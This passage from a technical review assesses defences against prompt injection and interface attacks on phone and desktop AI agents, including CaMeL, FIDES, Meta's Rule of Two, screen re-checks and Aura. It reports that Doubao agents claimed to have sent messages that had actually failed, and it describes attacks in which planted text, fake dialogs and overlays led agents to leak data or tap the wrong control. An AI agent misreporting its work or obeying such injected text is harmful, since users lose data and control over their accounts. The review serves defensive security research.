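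5. Code then execute: the planning model writes a short program that can use tools and call other models to process untrusted text. This is more flexible than a fixed list of actions, but hostile text can still change the content the program handles.
6. Context minimisation: the system deletes text from the model's input once it has served its purpose. If a customer's request for a car quote also contains a trick to get a discount, the system can turn the request into a database search and delete it before the model writes the answer.

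Only the last pattern, and in some cases the first, protects against hostile text in the user's own request, for instance when the user has pasted something from a website. The others depend on the request being trustworthy.

### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and adds a check on where each value came from. Willison (2025), who had proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

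Suppose a user tells a phone agent to "reply to Anna with the address in her last message". Anna has pasted a restaurant's details into that message, and the pasted text also contains a hostile instruction to send the user's latest login code to a stranger. With CaMeL, the agent would work as follows:

1. The planner, a model that sees the user's request and a description of the available tools but no messages, writes a short program. The program fetches Anna's last message, extracts an address from it and sends the address to Anna.
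2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the message and tags it with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A second model reads the message and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't fetch or send the login code even if the hostile instruction fools it completely.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable that keeps the message's tags. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a hostile instruction that reaches the second model can change only the value of such a variable.
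5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the action against the security policies, which are also ordinary code. The recipient came from the user, and Anna may read text from her own message, so the reply goes out. If a policy forbids an action, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

The table shows what an attacker could still achieve in this example.

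| What the hostile text attempts | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send the login code to a stranger | Blocked | The program has no step that fetches a code or writes to a stranger |
| Send the reply to someone else | Blocked | The recipient came from the user's request |
| Replace the address with a link to a fake login page | Blocked only if the program or a policy rejects links | The second model chooses the text |
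| Replace the address with a false one | Succeeds if it fools the second model | A false address looks like any other address |
| Make the second model return nothing | The task fails | The program has no address to send |

Checking that the address appears in Anna's message would not help, because the attacker's false address appears there too. A policy that banned all untrusted text from outgoing messages would block the false address but also make the task impossible. The damage in this example is limited, since Anna may notice the mistake. But if the user had asked for a taxi to the address, the agent could have sent them to a place the attacker chose.

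### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's first guarantee concerns control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order. Hostile text can't add an action that the planner didn't write, but it can influence which of the planned branches the program takes. For example, if the program is written to call Anna when her message contains no address, an attacker may be able to trigger that call.

The policies concern which values go into which actions (data flow). They can stop private data from reaching someone who isn't allowed to see it, but they can't ensure that an answer is correct.

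*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) supports part of this with computer-checked proofs. In one example, a tagged version of the dual-LLM design stayed secure no matter how the reading model behaved. But an attacker who could see the full contents of requests the checker refused could still learn about the user's private notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool was harmless. Vendors would therefore have to be careful about what they put in error messages and logs.

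The software that tracks the tags can also have gaps. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a language designed for security instead, because strong guarantees about information flow are difficult in Python. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a value can keep its "trusted" tag even when an untrusted condition determined it, particularly when the program skips the branch that would have changed it.

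### CaMeL with several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on systems in which a main agent delegates parts of a task to other agents. They adapted AgentDojo's tasks and ran 949 attack cases per model in each set-up. They turned off all the policies, so the results measure only how well CaMeL protects control flow.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
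|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In each of the few attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL, the main agent put text from an untrusted source into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner treated the text as a trusted request. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A hostile database entry reached the last agent along with the summary, and that agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. A phone assistant that passes a message on to a booking agent could make the same mistake.

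The extended version prevents this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving planner gets only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

GPT-5.5 withstood every attack even without CaMeL, so this test can't show whether CaMeL helps it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed, as they did against every model in the contest.

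Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. The average drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending CaMeL across agents lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

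The researchers first had to add a description of what each tool returns, because the planner writes its program before it sees any results. They consider this a small, one-time job. It would be harder on a phone, where an agent may have to use thousands of apps that it can operate only through the screen.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, gives every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too, a technique known as taint tracking. The result is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the whole:

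readers of the combination = readers of the first part ∩ readers of the second part

If Anna and Ben may read one note, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Before each action, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first lets the agent take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to the decision to take it. The second lets the agent send data only to people who may read it. Aura also uses data labels.

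Labels alone would soon stop an agent from acting, because once the planner has read one untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted and the first policy blocks it. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted data with variables that the planner can pass on without seeing their contents. Unlike CaMeL's planner, which writes the whole program at the start, FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time and can read any data that wouldn't lower its level of trust.

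Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the task success rates without any attacks.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

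Hiding untrusted data clearly helped in three of the four settings, but FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policy checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Much of the remaining loss was intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, and the policies forbid this.

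Without policy checks, the researchers counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES. With the checks, they counted none on either agent. AgentDojo's scoring still listed three successes against FIDES, but the researchers did not count cases in which the policies allowed the action or the attack only altered text. That is reasonable for testing whether the policies work, but it also leaves out harm like the false address in the reply to Anna.

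The labels in this test were also unusually accurate, because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A phone maker has no list of attacks to work from and would have to decide for itself whether to trust a contact's name, a calendar entry or a downloaded file.

FIDES's secrecy guarantee covers direct flows, such as private text copied into a message, but not what an outsider can infer from which actions the agent takes, or when. If the agent books a clinic only when a private test result is positive, the clinic learns the result from the booking, even though the agent never sends it. A stricter rule could prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it impractical because the agent could do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading private data.

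### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

CaMeL and FIDES were built for agents that call named functions, but most phone agents tap and type instead. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts both designs to agents that operate a computer's screen. The planner can't look at the screen, so it writes a program that anticipates what might appear. At each step, a second model describes the screen, a check compares the description with what the planner predicted, and the program follows one of its prepared branches.

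These programs contain 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about five and four in those for AgentDojo. About half of the steps in these programs are fallbacks that never run.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a strong model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Judging by their figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically scored tasks without protection. With isolation, it completed 62 of these (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The lower figure is more relevant to a phone because, unlike in a benchmark, a user can't undo a failed attempt that sent a message or payment.

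The design used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The version based on FIDES used almost 30 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

Hostile text can't add a step to these programs, but a deceptive picture can steer the agent into the wrong branch. Many of the programs include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. The researchers made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and landed on the attacker's website. As defenses, they tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure and asking a second model to check, but some versions of the attack got past both.

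As with Progent, policies are harder to apply to taps. In the example with Anna, a function could look up her number in the contacts, but an agent that works from the screen has to find her name in a list of chats and might reply to a stranger who uses the same name and photo.

### The Rule of Two

Few vendors have rebuilt their agents around separate planners and labels. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that needs much less engineering. An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

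- it can process untrusted input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should at least have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The table applies the rule to some tasks on a phone.

| Task | Untrusted input | Private data | Changes or communicates | May run unsupervised |
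|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise new messages on the screen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compare hotel prices in a browser without the user's logins | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send Ben the user's own holiday dates | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reply to Anna with the address in her message | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent can also switch between combinations. For instance, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its internet connection before it opens the user's files.

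Meta's rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent that has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers harmful actions such as deleting files. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) called Meta's rule the best practical advice available while no reliable defence exists.

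But he soon objected, in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". An agent with no access to private data can still do damage, for example by posting a scam under the user's name. Meta has since changed the diagram. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the worst consequences and as a supplement to least privilege.

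The rule also depends on where a session ends, because a new session helps only if nothing hostile carries over. The false memories that Zenity planted in AgentCore's agents would have survived a restart. It can be hard to tell whether an agent communicates with the outside world. In ForcedLeak, displaying an image was enough to send data to an attacker, so even an agent that only displays a summary may be able to leak data.

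Most useful tasks on a phone involve other people's messages, private data and some action, so under this rule a phone agent would need the user's approval for nearly everything. Meta acknowledges that this safeguard is limited when users approve requests without checking them or the agent runs tasks in the background.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Separation works best when the planner can decide on every action from the user's request alone. Replying to Anna is such a task, because the agent takes the same actions whatever the address is. If the user says "deal with Anna's message", the planner can't decide from the request alone whether to answer a question, add a date to the calendar or pay a bill.

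Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way. About 20 of them depended on what the agent found. The share was about 5% for office tasks and 10% for travel tasks, but over 40% for banking and chat tasks.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw with CaMeL had this cause. An ordinary agent can use another tool if it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches its planner anticipated. Some programs also continued with the wrong data. When one agent couldn't find figures for the requested period, it returned those for a nearby period, and the main agent's program used them without detecting the mismatch.

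FIDES can relax the separation slightly. If a user wants the agent to create a calendar entry whenever an email asks for a meeting, the planner needs only a yes or no from the second model. That answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain a hostile instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to see it and act on it. The second model then extracts the date and time, which go into the calendar without the planner reading them. An attacker could still add a false meeting, but couldn't make the agent do anything else.

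The same method works with a short list of choices, such as Costa and colleagues' example of scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. An attacker can influence which one the agent picks. A false meeting would be a nuisance, but forwarding could expose a private email if the attacker also influenced who received it. To prevent this, a vendor would have to fix the recipient in advance, check who may read the email or ask the user.

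Some requests can't be made safe this way, because the user wants the agent to follow someone else's instructions. If a landlord writes "please pay the deposit to this account" and the user tells the agent to do what the message says, the user has asked the agent to follow an untrusted instruction. The agent can show the user the account and ask for approval, but no label can establish whether the account belongs to the landlord.

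## Checking the screen and the target app before acting

An agent can make the right decision and still press the wrong button if the screen changes before it taps. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to send a message when a phone call comes in. The call screen appears while the model is still working, so the tap meant for "send" answers the phone. Separating instructions from untrusted content wouldn't prevent this, because the model never read anything false. The agent needs ordinary code that checks the screen and the app at the moment of the tap.

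### Re-reading the screen just before a tap

Qian and colleagues attacked six Android agents and, for five of them, measured the delay between reading the screen and tapping. The average delay ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, which gives a hostile app plenty of time to bring up a different screen. Single taps landed where the researchers wanted in every trial. Their hostile app had none of the permissions Android classes as dangerous, and none of the 67 malware scanners on VirusTotal flagged it.

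The obvious remedy is to check the screen again before tapping. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) tested this on desktop agents. Just before each click, the program takes a second screenshot and compares it with the first, both around the click target and across the rest of the screen. It also looks for suspicious new windows. If it finds a change, the agent doesn't click. The check stopped all 180 clicks in trials where a window appeared or came forward, and it added less than 0.1 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 30 undisturbed trials.

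The score of 180 out of 180 slightly overstates the check's usefulness, because in 90 of those trials the new window was a corner banner or a dialog that had redirected no clicks even without the check. The check triggers when 0.2% of the screen changes, which on a 1080 by 2400 pixel phone is a 72 by 72 pixel square, smaller than an app icon. A phone agent with the same settings would stop for every harmless notification, and animated adverts would trigger the check constantly.

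Zero false alarms in 30 trials is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. Even at 5%, an agent that taps 20 times per task would stop at least once in about 64% of its tasks. A stop isn't serious if the agent reads the new screen and decides again, but a hostile app could keep interrupting it.

The check is nearly useless against changes that leave no visible trace. It stopped only 1 of 45 attempts to redirect a click with an invisible layer on a web page, and that one only because of unrelated flicker in the browser. Android's invisible overlays pose the same problem. If the overlay was already there when the agent took its first screenshot, the second will look identical. To catch it, the agent needs to know which windows lie above the button, and it can't get that information from a screenshot.

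Slow checks can increase the risk. Xu decided against asking a second model to review the screen because the review would have added about five seconds, nearly as long as the original delay. Qian and colleagues found that making agents reason for longer as a safety measure gave the attacker more time. An agent that consults a reviewing model or waits for the user's approval should therefore do the quick comparison last, just before the tap.

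### Checking which app is in front

The agents in *Mind the Gap* did not check which app would receive their taps. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing which app is in front before and after each action, and keeping a list of the apps the task needs. This should work well against their fake WeChat login page, because the page belongs to a different app and Android can identify that app however exact the copy is.

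The check has to happen before the tap, because a payment may already have gone through by the time of a later check. A list of permitted apps doesn't help on its own. Qian and colleagues found that restricting agents to certain apps made their attack easier. When an agent noticed it was in the wrong app, it assumed it had made a mistake and returned to the hostile app, which could then redirect the next tap. The restriction apparently influenced the agent's next step, but nothing blocked the tap itself. Code should drop the tap if the app in front isn't the expected one, and after a mismatch the agent should probably stop and tell the user instead of trying again.

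Relying on the model to notice that something is wrong is risky. In another test, the same six agents suddenly faced a dialog asking them to confirm a deletion. They approved it in 1 of 60 trials, but in 34 of 60 when the hostile app had first displayed a plausible reason for deleting files.

Checking which app is in front does not stop several attacks. An overlay can cover a button while the expected app stays in front. The check can also pass after an app switch if the task legitimately involves both the app that causes the switch and the app that receives the tap. The expected app may also be the hostile one. In *MobileProbe*, fake dialogs that an altered app displayed in its own window worked 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the agent.

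### Verifying who made an app

An app's name, icon and package name are easy to copy, and all four commercial agents in AgentScan opened apps with forged package names. The app's digital signature is much harder to fake, because Android developers sign their apps with a private key and a forger without that key can't produce the same signature. An agent could, for example, store the fingerprint of WeChat's signing certificate and check that the installed app's certificate matches before opening it.

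The same check would help with deep links, such as the Meituan searches that a hostile app captured in AgentScan. If the agent verifies the Meituan app's signature and then specifies that app as the link's recipient, the search goes to Meituan.

A signature check would also expose the altered apps in *MobileProbe*, because whoever altered them had to sign them with a different key. But the user in that scenario may have chosen the unofficial version because it has no adverts, and may want the agent to use it anyway. The vendor would have to decide whether the agent refuses or only warns.

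Somebody also has to maintain the list of genuine signatures. A phone maker with its own app store is well placed to do this, but the developer of a third-party agent is not. For an unfamiliar app, that developer could at least have the agent check that the signature hasn't changed since it first used the app.

A signature shows who made an app but not whether the developer is honest. The hostile app in *Mind the Gap* could have had a valid signature of its own. A signature also doesn't help when a stranger's message appears in a genuine app. Hostile text of this kind worked 78% to 82% of the time in *MobileProbe*.

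### Comparing the screenshot with the view tree

In AgentScan, Agent-D had different weaknesses depending on whether it used images or the view tree. Wu and colleagues concluded from results like this that agents should compare the two. A button that appears in the image but not in the tree may be forged, and text that appears only in the tree may be meant to mislead the agent.

Giving the model both sources is not the same as comparing them. *Not an A11y* describes a test app that put an instruction in the view tree without displaying it. The agent framework MobileRun ran on two models, first with the view tree alone and then with screenshots as well:

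| Model | Attacks that succeeded with the view tree alone | With screenshots added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4:31B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3.6:35B | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The screenshots showed that the instruction wasn't on the screen, but the models mostly followed it anyway. In one of four set-ups, adding screenshots lowered the average success rate across all attacks in the study from 89% to 62%. In the other three, the change ranged from a 12-point fall to a 5-point rise. With five trials per attack and set-up, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

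*Not an A11y* proposes an explicit check that the accessibility tree matches the screen, but doesn't test one. Such a check would have to tolerate some legitimate differences, because picture buttons often have written descriptions for blind users that appear only in the tree, and some apps put very little in the tree. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on desktop agents, a disguised advert got past a similar comparison. The check would also miss hostile text in a calendar entry that the user can see, because the text appears in both the tree and the screen.

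Some harmful effects, such as a changed settings file, appear in neither source. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a model that judges screenshots and actions with fixed rules that look for changed system files and sensitive text such as card numbers. Its benchmark has 204 recorded runs, half of them unsafe, and the paper reports improvements of 10% to 30% over earlier detectors on several measures. However, the file rule detects a change only after it happens, so it can cut a long attack short but can't prevent the first harmful tap.

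### AgentScan's trial on Mobile-Agent-v2

Wu and colleagues tried several of these ideas together on Mobile-Agent-v2, one of the research frameworks they had attacked. They changed it to tie each action more closely to elements in the view tree and on the screen, match the user's instruction more strictly against on-screen text, and validate the screen before acting, then repeated the attacks.

| Attack | Successes before | Successes after | 95% interval for the true rate after |
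|---|---|---|---|
| Injected on-screen text | 10/10 | 2/10 | 6% to 51% |
| Fake button | 9/10 | 2/10 | 6% to 51% |
| Invisible overlay | 10/10 | None | 0% to 28% |
| Pop-up just before the tap | 10/10 | None | 0% to 28% |
| App with a copied icon | 10/10 | None | 0% to 28% |
| Harmful instruction | 5/10 | 1/10 | 2% to 40% |
| Malformed text | 2/10 | 0/10 | 0% to 28% |

The intervals use the Wilson method, a standard calculation for small samples, and assume that "none" means none in ten trials. They are so wide that, after the changes, injected text might still work on anywhere from one attempt in seventeen to half of them. Each of the ten trials used a different task, so each rate is an average over tasks like those, and a particular task could be much more or less vulnerable.

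Ten trials are enough to show that the defences had an effect on fake buttons. If they had none, a gap as large as nine against two would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for harmful instructions, where chance would produce a gap as large as five against one about 14% of the time. For malformed text, the figure is about 47%, so that row provides almost no evidence of an effect.

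The result for invisible overlays is puzzling because the researchers say their overlay changes neither the look of the screen nor the view tree, the two things the improved agent checks. Perhaps the agent pressed the element directly instead of tapping a point on the screen, but the paper doesn't explain the result. It also doesn't test the three changes separately, so a developer can't tell which one stopped which attack.

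The other four attacks, which used forged package names, intercepted deep links, private data in logs and false view-tree elements, had already failed on Mobile-Agent-v2 before the changes. The first two had worked on all four commercial agents, so the trial provides no evidence about defences against those agents' most consistent weakness. The attack using false view-tree elements still failed after the changes, even though Mobile-Agent-v2 now relied on the view tree as well as screenshots, which could have made it vulnerable.

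The section on defences gives no task success rate either, so an agent that never tapped anything would get a perfect score in this table. Matching instructions strictly against on-screen text could plausibly block many legitimate actions, for instance when the user asks for "the usual" and the button reads "Reorder". Without a task success rate, a vendor can't judge whether the changes are worth adopting.

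In their abstract, Wu and colleagues promise "a set of defensive design principles and practical recommendations", but the body contains no list of principles. It has the three changes in a short paragraph, the advice to cross-check sources, and a general call for better screen verification, input validation and anomaly detection. These are sensible directions, but they aren't a design that a phone maker could implement.

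### Protecting screenshots, typed text and logs

Checking the screen doesn't help if another app can alter the screenshot before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues propose a defence against each attack they carried out on the link between phone and computer, but they didn't test these defences as a set.

| Attack | Proposed measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Another app alters the saved screenshot | Send the image directly, without saving a file on the phone | False content that was on the screen itself |
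| Another app receives text that the agent broadcasts to its keyboard | Address the text to one app, or allow only apps signed by the same developer | Apps that can read the text field after the text arrives |
| An app with accessibility access records typed text | Keep secrets out of shared storage and delete temporary files | The attack itself |
| The computer runs text from the screen as a command | Pass the text as data, separate from the command | Nothing, if the agent does this everywhere |

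The first and last measures are thorough and take little effort, and MobA already sends its screenshots this way. The third, deleting temporary files afterwards, doesn't stop the attack it is meant for, because Android reports each change in a text field to apps with accessibility access. It would be better if the agent never typed the secret. It can stop at the login page and let the user enter the password, although a hostile app with accessibility access could record that too. Using a fingerprint would avoid typing altogether.

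Logs can also leak private data. Wu and colleagues collected logs through the debugging link and found screen contents and tap positions in Agent-A's, and several rounds of the user's instructions in Agent-D's. Other apps are most likely to be able to read these logs on phones where debugging is on or the owner has removed Android's usual restrictions.

The vendor can fix this by keeping the user's words and the screen's contents out of the shared system log. It should still keep some records, because it may need them to recognise a hijacking. An encrypted record that only the agent can open and that the agent deletes after a few weeks would serve both purposes reasonably well.

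### Hidden pixels and imitation dialogs

Zhang and colleagues leave two problems open. One is that a screenshot contains pixels people can't see, such as those the phone's rounded corners cut off. They write that this problem has no straightforward and effective software solution, and elsewhere they call masking the corners a workaround.

Masking looks better than that. Android tells apps the radius of the corners and the position of the camera cutout, so an agent can black out these areas before the model sees the image. On the Pixel 4 that the researchers used, the corners have a radius of 132 pixels. The hidden part of each corner is what remains of a square after removing a quarter circle:

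hidden area of four corners = 4 × (1 − π/4) × 132² ≈ 15,000 pixels

This is about 0.6% of the screen, and the user can't see anything there anyway.

Faint text in the middle of the screen is harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest increasing the contrast of the screenshot so that the text either becomes visible or disappears, but they consider this only partial protection. Clearer text may even help the attacker if no person is looking, as may happen when an agent such as Doubao works on a virtual display. Erasing faint detail would be safer, but many apps use pale grey for legitimate labels.

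Android also gives agents no trusted sign that a dialog is genuine. Checking which app is in front exposes a fake page from another app, but not a dialog that an app draws in its own window to look like a system message. People would struggle to spot these dialogs too. Ten people who rated successful attacks from *MobileProbe* gave the fake dialogs 4.7 out of 5 for authentic appearance, but only 3.4 for how reasonable the requested action seemed. An agent therefore has a better chance of catching a fake dialog by checking the requested action than by checking the dialog's appearance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Android could cryptographically sign genuine interface elements, which no agent developer can arrange alone.

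## Building the principles into the phone's operating system

Agent developers can't add several protections themselves, such as having Android sign its genuine dialogs. Those protections have to come from the operating system's maker or from a device vendor that modifies the system.

One principle is proof of identity. Apps can't recognise an agent's taps, and Zou and colleagues point out that many apps have defences that treat automated taps as a sign of malware. A developer who wants to let an agent in has to weaken those defences for everyone.

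Android can identify which app drew each part of the screen, but an agent that works from screenshots can't. Malware or a hijacked agent that can edit the agent's log can erase evidence of an attack. Zou and colleagues found that such logs are often short-lived or stored as plain text that other software can change. An operating system could keep the log where the agent can't reach it.

### Aura's three parts

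Aura, the operating-system design that Zou and colleagues published in February 2026, does away with operating apps through their screens. Each app's developer supplies a small agent for that app, and the phone's own agent sends it requests. The design has three parts:

- The system agent turns the user's request into a plan and hands out the steps. It comes from the device maker but can't operate other companies' apps itself.
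- The app agents carry out the steps. Each is confined to its own app and receives only the details it needs. Some are simple functions, such as a calculator, and others use a language model of their own.
- The Agent Kernel is a protected part of the operating system that handles every message between the other two.

The kernel runs in the phone's trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that ordinary software can't read or change. When the phone starts, the hardware checks the kernel's code. If the check fails, the kernel doesn't load and no agent can run.

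Every agent needs an identity card, which a central registry signs:

identity card = registry's signature on (identifier, public key, maximum permissions)

The identifier combines the developer, the app and the user's account. The maximum permissions list the kinds of data and the web domains that the agent may ever request, so the registry can reject a calculator that requests camera access. The matching private key never leaves the trusted hardware. A forged WeChat could get a card in WeChat's name only if the registry made a mistake.

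### A restaurant booking in Aura

The hypothetical request "Book a table for four at Casa Verde on Friday and message Ben the time" would go through most of Aura's checks. In this example, the restaurant's description contains a hostile instruction for agents to send the user's contacts to a website.

1. The kernel screens the request for forbidden phrases and private details. If it finds a card number, for instance, it asks the user before sending the text to a cloud model.
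2. The system agent plans three steps: find a table, book it and message Ben. It also works out which permissions each step needs.
3. The kernel checks the booking agent's card and confirms that the permissions are within the card's maximum. It then gives the agent a token that works only for that running copy of the program.
4. The booking agent returns the free tables and the restaurant's description, signed with its key. The kernel verifies the signature, puts markers around the text to identify it as data, and labels it untrusted.
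5. The system agent chooses 8 pm. Before the booking goes out, the kernel checks the web domain against the card, and a model called the validator compares the action with the user's request. If the action looks risky or ambiguous, the kernel asks the user.
6. The time for Ben comes from an untrusted reply, so the kernel asks the user to approve it before the messaging agent sends it.
7. The kernel keeps an encrypted record of the request, the plan, the replies and the sensitive actions on the phone.

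If the hostile line fools the booking agent's model, the agent still can't read the contacts unless its card allows it, and the kernel blocks any website not listed on the card. Some of Aura's other checks are less dependable because a language model carries them out.

| Check | What enforces it | If hostile text fools the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity cards and tokens | Cryptography | Still works |
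| Maximum permissions | Ordinary code | Still works |
| Permitted web domains | Ordinary code | Still works, but data can go to a permitted domain |
| Approval of untrusted values | Ordinary code and the user | Works if the user reads the request |
| Permissions for each step | The system agent's model | May allow too much, up to the maximum |
| Markers around outside text | The system agent's model | May fail |
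| Comparison with the user's request | The validator | May fail |

Zou and colleagues claim too much when they write that the markers, together with a warning in the prompt of the system agent (SA), ensure that hostile text "cannot alter the SA's control flow". They also suggest repeating the safety instructions after the outside text, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated both marking and repetition. Unlike CaMeL's planner, Aura's reads untrusted text.

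The kernel also has no access to the content inside each app, so it may approve "post a comment" even when the comment endorses hate speech. Aura therefore relies on each app's developer to build in suitable refusals.

An optional faster mode weakens the protection further. Once the validator has approved a kind of action, later actions of that kind go ahead while it checks them in the background. If it finds a problem, it warns the user and withdraws the shortcut, but by then the agent could already have sent a message to a stranger.

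### Aura's test against Doubao

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, an existing benchmark for phone agents. Of these, 35 were everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, and 45 were tasks in which the agent could do something harmful.

| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
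| Harmful tasks carried out | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| Average time per everyday task | 441 s | 513 s | 69 s |

The paper's abstract gives Doubao's attack success rate as about 40%, but the introduction gives it as "over 50%". The results support the 40% figure. The higher figure may come from leaving out ten tasks with indirect prompt injections, since 18 of the remaining 35 is 51% and 19 is 54%.

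Those ten tasks are the closest to the attacks that researchers report to phone makers. Both versions of Doubao resisted all ten, so Aura can't have done better on them. Its whole advantage comes from the other 35 tasks, which cover ethics, offensive content, bias and private information. In one, the user asks the agent to fill in the gaps in a memo about making an illegal chemical. In another, the user asks it to comment on a post that turns out to contain hate speech. An agent should refuse both requests, but neither involves hijacking. The drop from about 40% to 4.4% is therefore no evidence that Aura is harder to hijack.

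The 13 tasks about private information are more relevant. Doubao Standard failed seven of them and Doubao Pro failed five. In one example, the user asked the agent to forward a seminar memo, which included an instruction to keep the passcode out of the message. Doubao sent the passcode anyway. Aura's validator detected the conflict and blocked the message.

The comparison wasn't fair to Doubao, a product on sale that had to operate real apps through their screens. Aura ran on a simulated phone, where its app agents called mock functions written for the test. It also used a different model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so some of its refusals may have come from Gemini rather than the kernel. A better test would have given Gemini 3 Flash the same mock functions without the kernel, then added the kernel's checks one at a time. Zou and colleagues call Aura "practically deployable", which a simulation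 can't establish, and they don't report how often it interrupted the user for approval.

The case for having agents call functions instead of reading screens is more convincing. On a phone without a SIM card, the screen showed that a text message had failed, but both versions of Doubao reported that they had sent it. In a Bluetooth task, the list of nearby devices kept refreshing, and Doubao waited indefinitely for it to stop. A function that returned "failed" in the first task and a finished list in the second would avoid both problems.

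The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because mock functions probably respond faster and more reliably than real apps. With 35 tasks each, a gap as large as 33 tasks completed against 27 would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the two systems were equally reliable. Aura's two failures on everyday tasks came from its models. In one, the system agent repeated the same call until it ran out of time, and in the other, the validator blocked a harmless action.

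### Hiding private data from the agent

Aura depends on thousands of developers writing agents for their apps. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version of Android that works with existing apps. It gives the agent a simplified text version of the screen, extra background displays and direct access to files. The agent can still use the ordinary screen when it has to.

AOHP mainly protects private data by keeping it away from the agent. When a page contains a card number, the phone stores the number in a vault and shows the agent a placeholder that identifies it only as a payment card. To pay, the agent sends the vault a request to use that card. Trusted software checks the policy, gets the user's approval if necessary, and enters the number into the form. The phone labels the data and tracks where it goes, even after the agent has copied it or combined it with something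 else.

This could stop a hijacked agent from leaking a home address to a stranger, because the agent would have only a placeholder and the user would have to approve sending the real address. But the phone first has to recognise the address in an old conversation. AOHP lets developers mark sensitive fields in their apps and uses detection rules where they haven't, so protection in most existing apps would depend on those rules.

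Zhao and colleagues did not test that case. They built a payment app, marked its sensitive fields themselves and ran five checks, all of which AOHP passed. For example, it hid account details, asked for consent before payments and refused requests outside its policy. These results show that the mechanism works as intended, but the checks didn't include an attacker trying to get round it. AOHP also lets the agent press controls without asking if they aren't marked as sensitive, so hostile text could still waste the user's time or change ordinary settings.

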